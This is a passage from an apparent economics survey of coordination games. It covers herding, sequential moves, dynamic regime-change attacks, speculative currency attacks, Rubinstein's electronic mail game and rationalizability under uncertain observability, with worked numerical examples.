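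Lee and Mason also find that an encouraging signal has more effect if it arrives before the first group moves than after, because it brings in early players, whose choices then encourage the late ones. Two economies can therefore receive the same news in a different order and reach different outcomes, even though the equilibrium is unique. An observer who saw only the outcomes could easily mistake this for multiple equilibria.

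### A few predecessors instead of a crowd

Costain (2007) argues in *A Herding Perspective on Global Games and Multiplicity* that the uniqueness result for global games is fragile. Several outcomes become possible again if most players see a few earlier choices before making their own, instead of all moving at once. The choices they see are final, so the result seems to contradict Dasgupta's.

In Dasgupta's model, so many people move early that θ fully determines the share who invest. When only a few people move first, the share also depends on which signals they happened to receive.

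In the benchmark game with c = 0.3 and σ_x = 0.1, a player with only a private signal attacks with a probability of about 40% when θ = 0.78. If five such players move first and everyone else copies the majority of them, that majority attacks 32% of the time, and the status quo then falls because everyone else joins in. With 51 early movers the chance is 7%, and with 501 it is less than 1 in 100,000. The fundamental is the same each time, so the different outcomes come entirely from chance among the early movers.

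Later players may see different people. Suppose players arrive one at a time, and each looks at three randomly chosen predecessors and copies the majority. If 60% of earlier players attacked, the next player attacks with probability 65%. If 80% did, the probability is 90%. An early lead therefore tends to grow. This resembles the herding of diners between two restaurants, except that attacking becomes the right choice if enough players copy it.

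Small samples alone are not enough to produce this effect. Suppose a very large crowd has already moved and 40% attacked. If the next large group arrives and each member looks at three people from that crowd, about 35% of the group will see a majority of attackers, every time. The luck in separate samples averages out, just like the errors in private signals. To produce the effect, luck has to influence choices while few people have moved, and then reach the rest through later choices that build on those early ones.

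In this example, luck matters only when θ is close to the early players' cutoff. At θ = 0.6, about 94% of people would attack on their own signals, and the chance that most of the first five hold back is only about 0.2%. Costain makes the broader claim that a small sample of observations makes his equilibrium behave like a sunspot equilibrium in a game where everyone knows θ. He speaks of a multiplicity of outcomes, which doesn't require several equilibria. A single herding equilibrium can lead to a crisis on one occasion and to calm on another, because chance differences in the first few moves play the role of the sunspot. A crisis would be as hard to predict from θ as it would be with several equilibria.

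### Visible moves that remove equilibria

Seeing earlier moves can also reduce the number of equilibria. In a 1985 model by Farrell and Saloner, which Lee and Mason describe, firms decide one after another whether to adopt a new technology. If everyone knows the payoffs, there is only one equilibrium in which each firm responds sensibly to any earlier moves, and coordination never fails.

The attack game gives the same result when a small number of players take turns. Suppose ten players move in sequence, everyone sees each move, and an attack needs six of them. If five have attacked when the last player's turn comes, the last player will join, because doing so wins 1 − c. The ninth player knows this, and so will attack if that brings the total to five. The same reasoning applies to every earlier player. As long as six attackers are still possible, the next player does best to attack, since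 the others will then follow. All ten therefore attack. Taking turns rules out the outcome in which nobody attacks because nobody expects anyone else to, which is an equilibrium when they all choose at once.

This is the best outcome for the players, since each of them gains 1 − c. An outsider would also want it in a joint investment, but it is the worst possible result for a sound bank, because depositors who can follow one another's moves will empty any bank they are jointly able to empty.

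Taking turns helps only if others can notice each player's choice and respond to it. With a continuum of players, a single attacker changes neither the total nor what anyone sees, so nobody can set off a response, and everyone can go on waiting for everyone else. Dasgupta reports that in 1995 Douglas Gale demonstrated multiple equilibria in dynamic coordination games with known payoffs, and that a version with a continuum of players has a continuum of equilibria.

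The guarantee of an efficient outcome in Farrell and Saloner's model also depends on firms knowing each other's preferences. When firms are unsure of these, a firm that would gladly switch if others did may hold back for fear that the next firm prefers the old technology. Farrell and Saloner found only one equilibrium in which all firms use the same rule, but could not exclude equilibria in which firms use different rules.

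One visible, well-informed person can be enough to coordinate even a very large crowd. Suppose that a leader knows θ exactly and moves first, in full view, with the same payoffs as everybody else. Because a failed attack costs c, the leader will attack only if the attack will succeed. Followers who see the leader attack can therefore be sure of success, whatever their own signals, and they all join. With everyone joining, an attack succeeds whenever θ is below 1, so the leader attacks at every such θ. The crowd cannot ignore the leader in equilibrium. If it did, the leader would attack only when the status quo was going to collapse by itself, and followers would then gain by joining.

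A leader's attack and a published record of many small attacks are both public signals, but they have opposite effects because each of the many early movers takes the reaction of the rest as given, while the leader acts to bring it about. The leader must also be credible. If the leader has only a noisy signal of θ, an attack is evidence of success but not proof, so a follower with a very different signal may stay out. If the leader has another reason to want a run, such as a bet against the bank's shares, followers can't infer from the attack that a run would succeed.

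### Options to leave or to wait

Many real decisions are only partly reversible. A lender may be able to leave a project halfway through but not join late, or join late but not leave. *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems* (Kováč and Steiner, 2013) examines whether such options make coordination easier. An option to reverse a choice can only help a person deciding alone, but when everyone has the option, it also makes other people's behaviour less predictable.

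In Kováč and Steiner's model, a project has an early stage and a late stage, each with its own profit. Players first decide whether to join based on a private signal. They then receive more private information, after which one of the two choices can be reversed. An exit option lets those who joined leave, while a delay option lets those who stayed out join. Kováč and Steiner compare each case with a project in which the initial choice is final.

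The effect depends on how profits in the two stages are connected. Forward spillovers occur when late profits depend on how many people took part early, for example because the early participants built the factory. Backward spillovers occur when early profits depend on how many people take part late, for example because early earnings are lost if the project later runs out of money.

| | Exit option | Delay option |
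|---|---|---|
| Forward spillovers only | Helps coordination | Harms it |
| Backward spillovers only | Harms it | Helps coordination |
| Neither | No effect | No effect |

The explanation extends the Laplacian beliefs in the benchmark game. Kováč and Steiner show that the marginal player at the start of a two-stage project judges the late stage as if every level of late participation were equally likely and there were no option to reverse. This is a shortcut for calculating the right choice, not a description of what the player believes.

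With an exit option, some people join and then leave, so early participation is at least as high as late participation. For any given number who stay to the end, more people helped at the beginning than if nobody could leave. The option makes joining more attractive if late profits depend on that early help, but less attractive if early profits depend on who stays. With a delay option, participation grows over time instead of shrinking, which reverses both effects.

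This agrees with Dasgupta's result that the option to delay makes success more likely. His model has a backward spillover, meaning that an early investor's return depends on how many people have joined by the end.

Kováč and Steiner's players learn from new private signals, whose precision does not depend on what anyone does, rather than from watching each other. A private look at a past total works like another signal of θ, so the same reasoning should apply when people learn from earlier choices, provided that there are many people and each has a separate view. It would not apply to a small group of large lenders, where one departure could lead the others to leave. Even among many small lenders, a right to leave can cause the failures it is meant to protect them from. If the first interest payments are safe only when most lenders stay, giving everyone the right to leave makes the original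 loan less attractive, and some projects that would have succeeded never find enough lenders.

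## What do players learn when an earlier attack has failed?

A bank that survives a run on Monday can face another on Tuesday. Depositors may not know how many people joined the first run, but they can all see that the bank is still open. They can infer that it was strong enough to withstand that run, and everyone knows that everyone else can infer this too.

In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) worked out how this shared knowledge affects later attacks. Each period brings a separate attack that has to succeed on its own, whereas early and late movers' numbers added up when they took part in a single attack. The fundamental θ and the players stay the same throughout. In each period, the players receive a new private signal of θ and choose again whether to attack, with the usual payoffs. They see whether the status quo fell, but not how many others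 attacked. If it fell, the game ends.

Players can combine all their private signals so far into one, whose noise in period t is σ_t. They also start with a common normal prior with mean p and standard deviation σ_p, which works like the public signal of θ in the one-period game. Angeletos and colleagues assume that σ_t never exceeds 2.51σ_p², so that there would be a single equilibrium if players could attack in only one period.

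### Nobody would attack alone

The first period is the same as the one-period game, so the contagion argument applies and the status quo falls if θ is below a single threshold, θ_1.

If the status quo survives, everyone knows that θ is above θ_1, which is above 0. So the status quo would certainly survive if nobody attacked, and no private signal, however low, can make a player want to attack alone. The contagion argument therefore no longer has a starting point at the lower end. In *Dynamic Speculative Attacks*, Chamley (2002) raised the same objection to using global games over several periods, because the players most eager to attack may already have done so, and the method then needs a new shock to replace them.

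Therefore, in every period after the first, there is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. If players receive no new information, this is the only equilibrium, because the first failure made everyone more pessimistic about an attack.

### The condition for a second attack

Suppose players expect a second attack to bring down the status quo if θ is below some θ_2, which must be higher than θ_1. Exactly θ_2 of them must attack when θ = θ_2, so the signal cutoff is

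x_2* = θ_2 + σ_2Φ⁻¹(θ_2).

Leaving survival aside, a player with this signal believes that θ is normally distributed with some mean m and standard deviation s. Weighting the signal and the prior by their precisions gives

1/s² = 1/σ_2² + 1/σ_p² and m = s²(x_2*/σ_2² + p/σ_p²).

The failed attack rules out every θ below θ_1. The second attack succeeds only if θ lies between θ_1 and θ_2, so the marginal player is indifferent when

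[Φ((θ_2 − m)/s) − Φ((θ_1 − m)/s)] / [1 − Φ((θ_1 − m)/s)] = c.

The left-hand side is close to zero if θ_2 is only just above θ_1, because the range in which the attack succeeds is then very narrow. It is also close to zero if θ_2 is almost 1, because the cutoff is then so high that the marginal player is nearly certain the status quo is too strong. In between, the probability of success may rise above c, and then at least two values of θ_2 satisfy the condition. In the one-period game, by contrast, the probability falls steadily as the threshold rises, so it equals c at only one threshold.

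### A two-period example

Let c = 0.5, p = 1 and σ_p = 1, so the shared prior favours the status quo, and let σ_1 = 1. In the first period, players attack if their signal is below about −0.57, and the status quo falls if θ is below 0.22. The table gives the marginal player's probability of success in the second period, first if there had been no earlier attack and then after one has failed.

| Possible threshold θ_2 | No earlier attack, σ_2 = 0.1 | After a failed attack, σ_2 = 0.2 | After a failed attack, σ_2 = 0.1 |
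|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 0.30 | 67% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 58% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 48% | 43% | 48% |
| 0.60 | 39% | 36% | 39% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 19% | 20% |

An equilibrium with an attack requires a threshold at which the probability is 50%. Without an earlier attack, there is one such threshold, at about 0.48. After a failed attack, there is none if σ_2 = 0.2, so the status quo is safe for the time being. If σ_2 = 0.1, there are two, at about 0.30 and 0.48, so there are three equilibria, including the one in which nobody attacks. The equilibrium with a threshold of 0.30 is fragile, like the middle attacks in earlier examples.

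A status quo with θ = 0.4 survives the first period, when about 17% of players attack it. In the second period, if σ_2 = 0.1, nobody attacks in one equilibrium, while in another 76% attack and bring it down. The players have the same information in both equilibria. With that information, the one-period game would have a unique equilibrium, since 0.1 and 1 are both far below the limit of 2.51.

### Why new private information makes another attack possible

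Players learn less from the failure of the first attack when their own information is good. Someone with a signal of 0.45 and noise of 0.1 already thought θ was unlikely to be below 0.22. As private noise vanishes, players with signals above θ_1 learn almost nothing from the failure, and the marginal player's probability of success approaches 1 − θ_2, as in the benchmark game. Once the noise is small enough, a second attack is therefore possible if θ_1 is below 1 − c and impossible if θ_1 is above it.

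Better private information also makes players rely less on the prior. If the prior is favourable to the status quo, it holds back the first attack, and players become more willing to attack as they give it less weight. If the prior is unfavourable, the first attack is already more aggressive than private information alone would justify, and nothing players learn later makes them want to attack again. When c = 0.5 and p is below 0.5, the only equilibrium has a single attack, in the first period. When c = 0.5 and p is above 0.5, there are infinitely many equilibria and no limit on the number of attacks, provided the game has no end date and private noise eventually falls towards zero. When c is above 0.5, there is also an intermediate range of priors for which attacks may continue for a while but must eventually stop.

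With the benchmark game's uniform prior, θ_1 is exactly 1 − c, so there would be no further attacks after the first. Multiple equilibria here depend on players sharing some reason, before the first attack, to think the status quo is strong.

Grafenhofer and Kuhle argue that past actions are just another signal of θ and so favour a single equilibrium. Their argument holds for late movers who each have a private view of early choices, but not for repeated attacks, where everyone shares the news that the status quo has survived. That news leaves nobody willing to attack alone. In the example, more precise private information creates the additional equilibria.

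### Calm and crisis

A failed attack makes the next one harder, and the more aggressive it was, the longer players go without attacking again. Suppose the players in the example make the larger of the two possible second attacks and it fails. Everyone then knows that θ is above 0.48. No later threshold can exceed 0.5, so a third attack could succeed only if θ is between 0.48 and 0.5. Nobody attacks until private noise has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.007. A third attack then becomes possible, but it may happen immediately, much later or never.

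Angeletos and colleagues call these alternating phases tranquility and distress. In this model, a sudden attack can end a long calm without any worsening of the economy, because θ does not change. Players gradually learn more, until a small improvement in their information makes a large attack possible.

They also conclude that fundamentals may predict whether a currency is eventually devalued, but not when speculators will attack it or how often. In the example, a status quo with θ above 0.5 survives in every equilibrium but may face many attacks. If θ is below 0.22, the status quo falls immediately. Between these values, whether it eventually falls depends on which equilibrium the players follow.

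The model also suggests why a defence might work only for a time. With σ_2 = 0.1, a central bank could rule out the second attack by raising the cost of attacking from 0.5 to just over 0.56, for instance through higher interest rates. As private information improves, the required cost rises towards 1 − θ_1 = 0.78. Angeletos and colleagues note that the defence may eventually become too expensive, so that it only postpones a crisis.

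A government may also try to influence what people learn from a failed revolt. In *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024), citizens have private signals of a regime's strength but are also unsure how cruel it is. A regime that isn't bound to be harsh can imitate one that is to discourage future revolts. This gives citizens a reason to stay home that doesn't depend on whether they think a revolt would succeed.

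Alternating phases do not prove that a game has multiple equilibria. Steiner's *Coordination Cycles* describes a game with a single equilibrium in which behaviour fluctuates although the economic environment stays the same. In this game, expecting to coordinate successfully tomorrow makes it harder to coordinate today.

### If players also see how large the attack was

Players who see only that a bank survived cannot tell whether it barely withstood a huge run or hardly anyone tested it. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004) therefore added noisy signals of the size of the previous attack, measured on the stretched scale Φ⁻¹(A), in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, an earlier draft of their article.

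If these signals are private, with noise σ_y, they multiply the precision of players' private information by 1 + 1/σ_y², as they did for late movers. In the two-period example, a second attack becomes possible once σ_2 is at most about 0.14. Private signals about the first attack can lower σ_2 that far without any other news about θ, but only if σ_y is also about 0.14 or less, which means an error of only three or four percentage points when 17% of players attacked. The signals have the same effect as any other improvement in private information, so an equilibrium in which nobody attacks still exists.

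A public record of the first attack, with noise σ_ε, works like a public signal of θ with noise σ_1σ_ε. Its effect depends on both its precision and the attack size it shows. Let σ_ε = 1 in the same example, with no new private information in the second period. At θ = 0.4 the true size of the first attack is 17%, but noise may make the record show much more. If it shows 58% or more, which happens about 12% of the time, a second attack becomes possible because players have enough reason to think the status quo is weak. Such an attack would bring down a status quo with θ = 0.4, and even some with θ above 0.5. If the record shows less than 58%, the status quo is safe in the second period.

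Calm normally follows a failed attack, but if people learn that the attack was large, another may follow immediately. In their 2007 article, Angeletos and colleagues describe this possible result as snowballing, as in models of herding.

They find that other public news has a similar effect. If players receive a new public signal of θ in each period, there are several equilibria whatever the prior. Sufficiently bad news makes an attack possible in any period, and after the first period there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks. Changes from calm to distress then depend partly on luck, so someone who knew θ but not the news could no longer be sure whether a status quo with θ between 0 and 1 would survive.

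### Learning while an attack builds up

In Chamley's model of currency attacks, speculators watch the exchange rate while an attack is under way. They do not know whether the number of potential attackers, which is fixed, is large enough to force a devaluation. The exchange rate can move within a band, and the central bank devalues if demand for foreign currency pushes it through the ceiling. Random trades by others make the rate a noisy public signal of how much the speculators have bought.

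In his numerical example, speculators think there is a 5% chance that their number is large. If it is, they have 130% of the buying power needed to force a devaluation. Otherwise they have 70%. The ceiling is 2.5% above the normal rate, and a devaluation would raise the price of foreign currency to 27.5% above the normal rate. Suppose that speculators had only one chance to buy and all took it. If their number was large, each would make 25% on the roughly three-quarters of the order that could be filled. If it was small, each would lose about 1.75%. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain is about 1% and the loss about 1.7%, so nobody would attack.

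A second period changes this calculation. If a fifth of speculators buy in the first period, they push the rate up by about 0.65% if there are many speculators and 0.35% if there are few. The rate typically moves 0.2% at random, so it is useful but imperfect evidence of how many there are. If the rate looks high, others buy in the next period, and if it does not, the early buyers can sell at a small loss. Chamley finds three equilibria in this example: one without an attack, a fragile one, and one in which some speculators buy early while others wait.

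The published version, *Dynamic Speculative Attacks* (Chamley 2003), also concludes that attacks require several periods. Learning helps attackers in Chamley's model because a high exchange rate is evidence that the attack has enough support. In Angeletos and colleagues' basic model, learning discourages attackers because the survival of the status quo is evidence that the earlier attack did not have enough support. Chamley's game also treats one attack at a time, because he assumes that an attack ends for good once no new speculators join.

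In his model, a central bank makes an attack more likely if it stabilises the exchange rate in a predictable way. Speculators who know that the bank sells foreign currency whenever the rate rises can allow for this when they interpret the rate, and they can also buy the currency more cheaply. Trades that speculators cannot observe or predict make the rate less informative and can prevent an attack.

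### When the fundamental drifts

Real banks and governments become weaker or stronger between attacks. If everyone can see these changes, Angeletos and colleagues' results change little. Periods of calm can start after good news and end after bad news. If the bank or government weakens enough, an attack can also become inevitable, which never happens after the first period when θ is fixed.

Shocks that nobody sees are harder to handle, because the status quo may have survived through luck. Its survival no longer rules out a low θ, so players with very low signals may again be willing to attack alone. If the shocks are small, each equilibrium of the original game still has a close counterpart over any given number of periods, except in borderline cases. A few players may now attack in periods when nobody attacked in the original equilibrium. But if the size of the shocks is fixed and private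 information in a period becomes extremely precise, that period has only one equilibrium. So when shocks are small, increasingly precise private information can first create several equilibria and later remove them.

In these versions the shocks are temporary and θ stays the same. If the strength of the status quo instead follows a random walk, in which each change adds to the last, players' old signals describe a past strength, and one number can no longer summarise everything a player has learned. Angeletos and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing all the players in each period. The new players have only a signal of the current strength and the knowledge that the status quo has survived so far. There are still several equilibria if the changes are small, so the result does not require players to remember the earlier attacks.

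In the model by Angeletos and colleagues, multiple equilibria require that past survival remain informative. They contrast it with a 1999 model by Morris and Shin, in which strength also follows a random walk but everyone learns its exact value at the end of each period. Survival then reveals nothing further, and each period is a separate game with one equilibrium.

*Coordinating Regime Switches* (Chamley, 1999) studies a game in which the distribution of players' costs of acting drifts at random. Each player knows their own cost and sees how many people acted in the past, and has to infer changes in the distribution from that behaviour. Under certain conditions the game has only one equilibrium, in which activity switches at random between high and low phases.

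A simpler game from Chamley's 2015 conference talk, *Discussion of "Coordinating Business Cycles"*, helps show the role of learning. Acting pays θ(1 + x) − 1, where x is the share of people who act, so a higher θ now favours action. If θ is known and lies between 0.5 and 1, high and low activity are both equilibria. If people instead learn θ exactly at the end of each period and have very precise private signals of the next period's θ, activity switches at θ = 2/3, whatever happened before. In Chamley's 1999 model, by contrast, activity at a value such as 0.8 can remain at its previous level, whether high or low.

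People learn little from activity when almost everyone does the same thing. Angeletos and colleagues point out that past activity in the 1999 model is informative only when fundamentals enter a region where some people would act, or refuse to act, whatever the others did. A society can therefore move a long way towards a switch before past behaviour shows any sign of it. Although the equilibrium is unique, someone who knew the current fundamentals but not the history could not predict the outcome.

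Over very long periods, drift can also make crises increasingly rare, though they do not stop altogether. Frankel (2012), in *Recurrent crises in global games*, considers global games with a unique equilibrium, in which behaviour changes sharply when a fundamental crosses a threshold. If the fundamental follows a random walk, it eventually spends nearly all its time at values where one action is best regardless of what others do. Suppose θ starts at 0.5 and changes by a typical 0.1 each period, and the game continues after a crisis. The chance that θ is between 0 and 1 is 38% after 100 periods but only 4% after 10,000.

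An earlier paper, *Shocks and Crises in the Long Run* (Frankel 2010), reaches a similar conclusion for a wide range of repeated games with many small, anonymous players, including a standard model of bank runs. Frankel shows that crises keep recurring only if the fundamental keeps returning to or crossing some fixed region, or if some player has no dominant action even at extreme values of the fundamental. He meets the second condition by adding a single large player whose best choice always depends on what the others do.

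## What if players see each other's information, or are unsure who can see whom?

In every model so far, players know who observes what. A depositor may misjudge the length of the queue, but knows that the others have looked at it too and how accurately they see it. Real observers are often less sure. Politicians in a test vote, for example, may not know whether their colleagues will find out how they voted. A conspirator may also know more about what another conspirator has heard than about the government they hope to overthrow.

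Two players are enough to study these cases. Suppose the status quo falls only if both attack, and attacking costs c = 0.6.

| | The other attacks | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

A player should attack if the other player is more than 60% likely to attack, so there are two equilibria, one where both attack and one where neither does. If the players had slightly different private information about the payoffs, as in a global game, only the equilibrium without an attack would remain, because the 60% threshold is above one half.

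### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that players may fail to attack together even after exchanging many messages. In his electronic mail game, adapted here to the payoffs above, the status quo is usually strong enough to survive even a joint attack. When it is weak, only Ann learns this directly, and her computer sends a message to Bob's. The computers then automatically confirm each message they receive, including confirmations. Each message is lost with a small probability ε, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

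If Bob's computer has received nothing, the status quo is probably strong, so he stays out. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went missing or Bob's reply did. The probability that her message went missing is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than one half, because a reply can go missing only if the message arrived. The chance that Bob attacks is therefore below one half, and Ann stays out too. The same argument applies to Bob after his first reply, to Ann after her second message, and so on. With ε = 0.01, the computers send about 100 messages on average when the status quo is weak, but neither player ever attacks.

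The argument depends on the cost c. If c were 0.4, Ann could attack after her first message, because the chance of about 49.7% that it arrived would be high enough.

### Glimpsing what the other player knows

*Observing Each Other's Observations in a Bayesian Coordination Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2015) adds a private signal of the other player's message count. The signal is correct with probability 1 − ψ and one too high with probability ψ. In the military version of the story, a general might see from a distance that the messenger is off to a good start.

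The glimpse can make an attack possible again. Suppose Ann attacks if her computer has sent at least two messages, which means that Bob's first reply arrived. Bob attacks if his computer has sent at least one message and his glimpse shows at least two from hers. His hardest case is when he has replied once and heard nothing more. Without the glimpse, he would think that his reply had probably gone missing. If the glimpse shows two messages from Ann, the probability that she really has sent two is

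(1 − ψ)(1 − ε) / [ψ + (1 − ψ)(1 − ε)].

With ψ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 90%, so Bob attacks. Ann is certain once she has sent two messages, because a glimpse never shows a number below the true count, so Bob's must show at least two. When the status quo is weak, the players attack together 98% of the time.

For small ε, this works whenever ψ is below about 1 − c, or 0.4 here. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* shows that a similar equilibrium exists for every larger number of messages Ann might wait for. The equilibrium in which nobody attacks also remains, since a lone attacker still loses.

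### Which signal should each player rely on?

In this example, Ann relies on her own count and Bob on his glimpse of it. Grafenhofer and Kuhle's main version puts the players in identical positions. Chance decides whose computer writes first, and neither player knows whose did. The players then must also coordinate on how to use their information. If Ann acts on her own count, Bob's best guide to her action is his glimpse of that count. If Bob acts on his glimpse, Ann's best guide to his action is her own count, because that is what he glimpsed. The players could equally well swap roles, or each could require both a high count and a high glimpse.

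Some rules fail, however. Suppose each player attacks only if their own count is at least two and their glimpse is at least three. A player with a count of three and a glimpse of two would know that the other player had sent exactly two messages and had a glimpse of at least three. The other player would therefore attack, and the first would want to break the rule and attack too.

The equilibria also differ in how often the players attack together. With ε = 0.1 and the lowest possible thresholds, they do so in 77% of weak cases if one player relies on the count and the other on the glimpse, but in only 73% if each player requires both. Dividing the roles sometimes lets them attack one message sooner.

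With c = 0.6 and reliable messages, the equilibria with divided roles exist when ψ is below about 0.25. (Grafenhofer and Kuhle's formula gives 0.5 because of a sign error.) This limit stays above zero as ε approaches zero, so the glimpses need not be more accurate than the messages. By contrast, the effect of a public signal of the fundamental depended on its precision relative to that of the private signals. Grafenhofer and Kuhle did not extend the model to the continuous signals of a global game.

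### Why one glimpse does more than a hundred messages

After a long exchange of messages, Ann and Bob both know that the status quo is weak, both know that the other knows, and so on for many levels. Common p-belief is a better measure than the number of levels of how close they are to common knowledge. The idea comes from *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989). An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has occurred, and everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event occurs. In the two-player attack game, players can coordinate on attacking when an event occurs if the event shows that the status quo is weak and is p-evident with p at least c.

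| What players observe | Event on which they might attack | Largest p for which it is p-evident |
|---|---|---|
| Their own message count (ε = 0.01) | Bob has received a message | 0.497 |
| Their own count and a glimpse of the other's (ψ = 0.1) | Ann has sent at least two messages | 0.90 |
| Private signals of θ, with a uniform prior | Both signals are below some cutoff | 0.50 |
| Private glimpses of the attack, with errors of at most 40 percentage points | Everyone attacks | 1 |

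Sending more messages does not raise the first number. Whatever number of messages the players choose as their cue to attack, one of them will sometimes have only just reached it and be unsure whether the other has. Similarly, a player whose signal of θ is exactly at the cutoff is unsure which side of it the other's signal is on, however precise the signals are.

The last row is the bounded-error case from the section on private glimpses of actions. In that case, an attack by everyone is common knowledge, so the players' own behaviour creates the common belief that sustains the attack. This is how the precise private information in *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* can support several equilibria.

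Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, explain the opposite case, in which players remain uncertain about each other. A player's rank belief is how likely they think it is that their own payoff parameter is higher than the other player's. If there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs, only one action is rationalizable, that is, survives players' reasoning about each other's reasoning. The benchmark game meets this condition because all players think they are equally likely to rank above or below anyone else, but the condition can fail when there is a public signal.

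### Doubts about whether the other player will see a move

Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, study two players who know the payoffs but may be unsure whether they are moving simultaneously or one will see the other's move before choosing. A player who has seen the other's move knows that the moves are not simultaneous, but a player who has not cannot tell whether the other will see theirs.

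In the attack game, let s be the probability that Bob will see Ann's move, and q the probability that he attacks if he does not see it. If he sees her attack, he will join. Attacking therefore gives Ann an expected payoff of

s + (1 − s)q − c,

while staying out gives her 0. If s is greater than c, she should attack whatever q is.

Suppose that neither player can see the other's move, and Bob knows this but thinks Ann is sure that he will see hers. He expects her to attack, so he attacks too. If Ann also knows that moves are hidden, but thinks that Bob has these beliefs, she attacks as well. The same reasoning works for any number of levels. Both players may know that moves are hidden, know that the other knows, and so on through fifty levels, but if the next level involves a player who is thought to expect to be seen, attacking is still the only rationalizable choice.

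When it is common knowledge that moves are hidden, this chain of reasoning cannot start. It is then reasonable for a player to attack if they expect an attack and to stay out otherwise. In this game, doubts about whether moves are observed can make attacking the only rationalizable choice, but they can never make staying out the only one, because a player who is sure of being seen always wants to attack.

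A player's hierarchy of beliefs consists of what they think about who sees whom, what they think the other player thinks about this, and so on. Suppose that either player would bring about the same outcome by moving first in full view of the other, as in the attack game. Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove a general result: for an open and dense set of hierarchies, this is the only outcome consistent with both players being rational and commonly believing that they are. "Dense" means that every hierarchy has one from this set arbitrarily close to it, and "open" means that small enough changes to a hierarchy in the set do not alter the result. Two hierarchies are close if they almost agree on the first k levels, for some large k.

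This definition of closeness ignores beliefs above level k, so the theorem does not imply that every slight doubt leads to an attack. Suppose each player thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will see their move, and both know this. If a player expects the other to stay out unless they see an attack, the expected payoff from attacking is 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.55, so staying out is reasonable. More generally, staying out is reasonable whenever it is common p-belief that moves are hidden, with p above 1 − c. A doubt can make attacking the only reasonable choice only if it removes this common belief, though it may leave the first fifty levels of beliefs almost unchanged.

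The result is weaker when the players' interests conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet at one of two places, and each has a different favourite. If they meet, the one whose favourite it is gets 4 and the other gets 2. If they miss each other, both get 0. If each thinks they are more likely than not to be seen, each goes to their own favourite, and they miss each other if moves are in fact hidden. Doubt on both sides about who can see whom therefore does not rule out either place. But suppose it is common knowledge that Bob might see Ann's move and that she cannot see his, perhaps because she moves first. Then the theorem selects her favourite for an open and dense set of hierarchies, so moving first can be an advantage even if nobody sees the move.

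Penta and Zuazo-Garin leave games with more players to future work. Their argument would not carry over directly to a run by a continuum of depositors. Nobody would change their behaviour after seeing one depositor's move, so even a depositor who expected to be seen would have no reason to lead.

### Doubts about payoffs can select either outcome

Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, consider uncertainty about payoffs instead. One of their examples is the attack game above with c = 0.6. First suppose that the cost might instead be 1.4, which would make attacking worse than staying out whatever the other player does. Ann knows the cost. If it is 0.6, the computers exchange messages as before, but half of all messages go missing. If it is 1.4, Ann stays out. If Bob receives no message, he thinks it two-thirds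 likely that the cost is 1.4, so he stays out too. A player whose last message got no answer always thinks it two-thirds likely that the other player did not receive it. By induction, both players stay out however many messages arrive.

If the other possible cost is −0.2, Ann always attacks when she learns that the cost is −0.2. Bob then attacks because the same two-thirds probability exceeds the required 60%, and so does Ann at the next level, and so on. In both versions, players who have exchanged many messages know that the cost is 0.6 and know through many levels that the other knows. Yet each version has only one rationalizable outcome, and the two outcomes are opposite.

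| Doubt in the attack game with c = 0.6 | Outcome it can select |
|---|---|
| Small private errors about payoffs, as in a global game | No attack |
| The cost might be 1.4 | No attack |
| The cost might be −0.2 | Attack |
| The other player might see one's move | Attack |

Weinstein and Yildiz prove a general version of this. They assume that for each action, some possible payoffs would make it best whatever the others did. In any model with finitely many types of player, a very small change in beliefs can then make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. An economist who knows only the first few levels of players' beliefs therefore cannot tell which outcome a fuller model would select. The single equilibrium of a global game comes from its particular information structure, and adding a different kind of small uncertainty might lead to a different outcome.

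This conclusion depends on treating beliefs as similar when their first few levels are similar. In the version that selects an attack, players initially think costs of −0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Kajii and Morris reach a different conclusion by requiring the actual payoffs to be very likely from the start. Under that requirement, a nearby model can select the outcome without an attack, but none can select the attack. The chain leading to an attack also breaks if fewer than a third of messages go missing, because the two-thirds probability then falls below 60%.

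In a chapter of Veiel's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Information Economics* (2025), Bergemann, Morris and Veiel propose a stricter definition. Two information structures are close if, with high probability, there is approximate common knowledge that players' beliefs are close under both. The chapter shows that this is the least demanding definition under which equilibrium outcomes change continuously. Under this definition, even a mail game with very reliable messages is far from a game in which both players learn whether the status quo is weak.

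### More than two actions

Private information may also leave several outcomes in games with more than two actions, even if nobody observes anyone else. The result by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner for games with many actions assumes that players are uncertain about a single number. In another chapter, Veiel lets two players receive noisy signals of every entry in the payoff table. With two actions, one outcome still remains in almost every game as the noise vanishes. With more actions, this can fail. In his example, Ann and Bob each choose one of four actions, a to d. If both know the payoffs, the game has three equilibria in which neither player randomises: (a, a), (c, b) and (d, d), with Ann's action first. But if they start from (b, a), they can take turns to improve their own payoffs and go round in a circle:

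| Current actions | Who switches | New action | Change in that player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b, a) | Bob | b | From 6 to 7 |
| (b, b) | Ann | d | From 7 to 8 |
| (d, b) | Bob | c | From 10 to 15 |
| (d, c) | Ann | c | From 15 to 16 |
| (c, c) | Bob | a | From 7 to 8 |
| (c, a) | Ann | b | From 4 to 8 |

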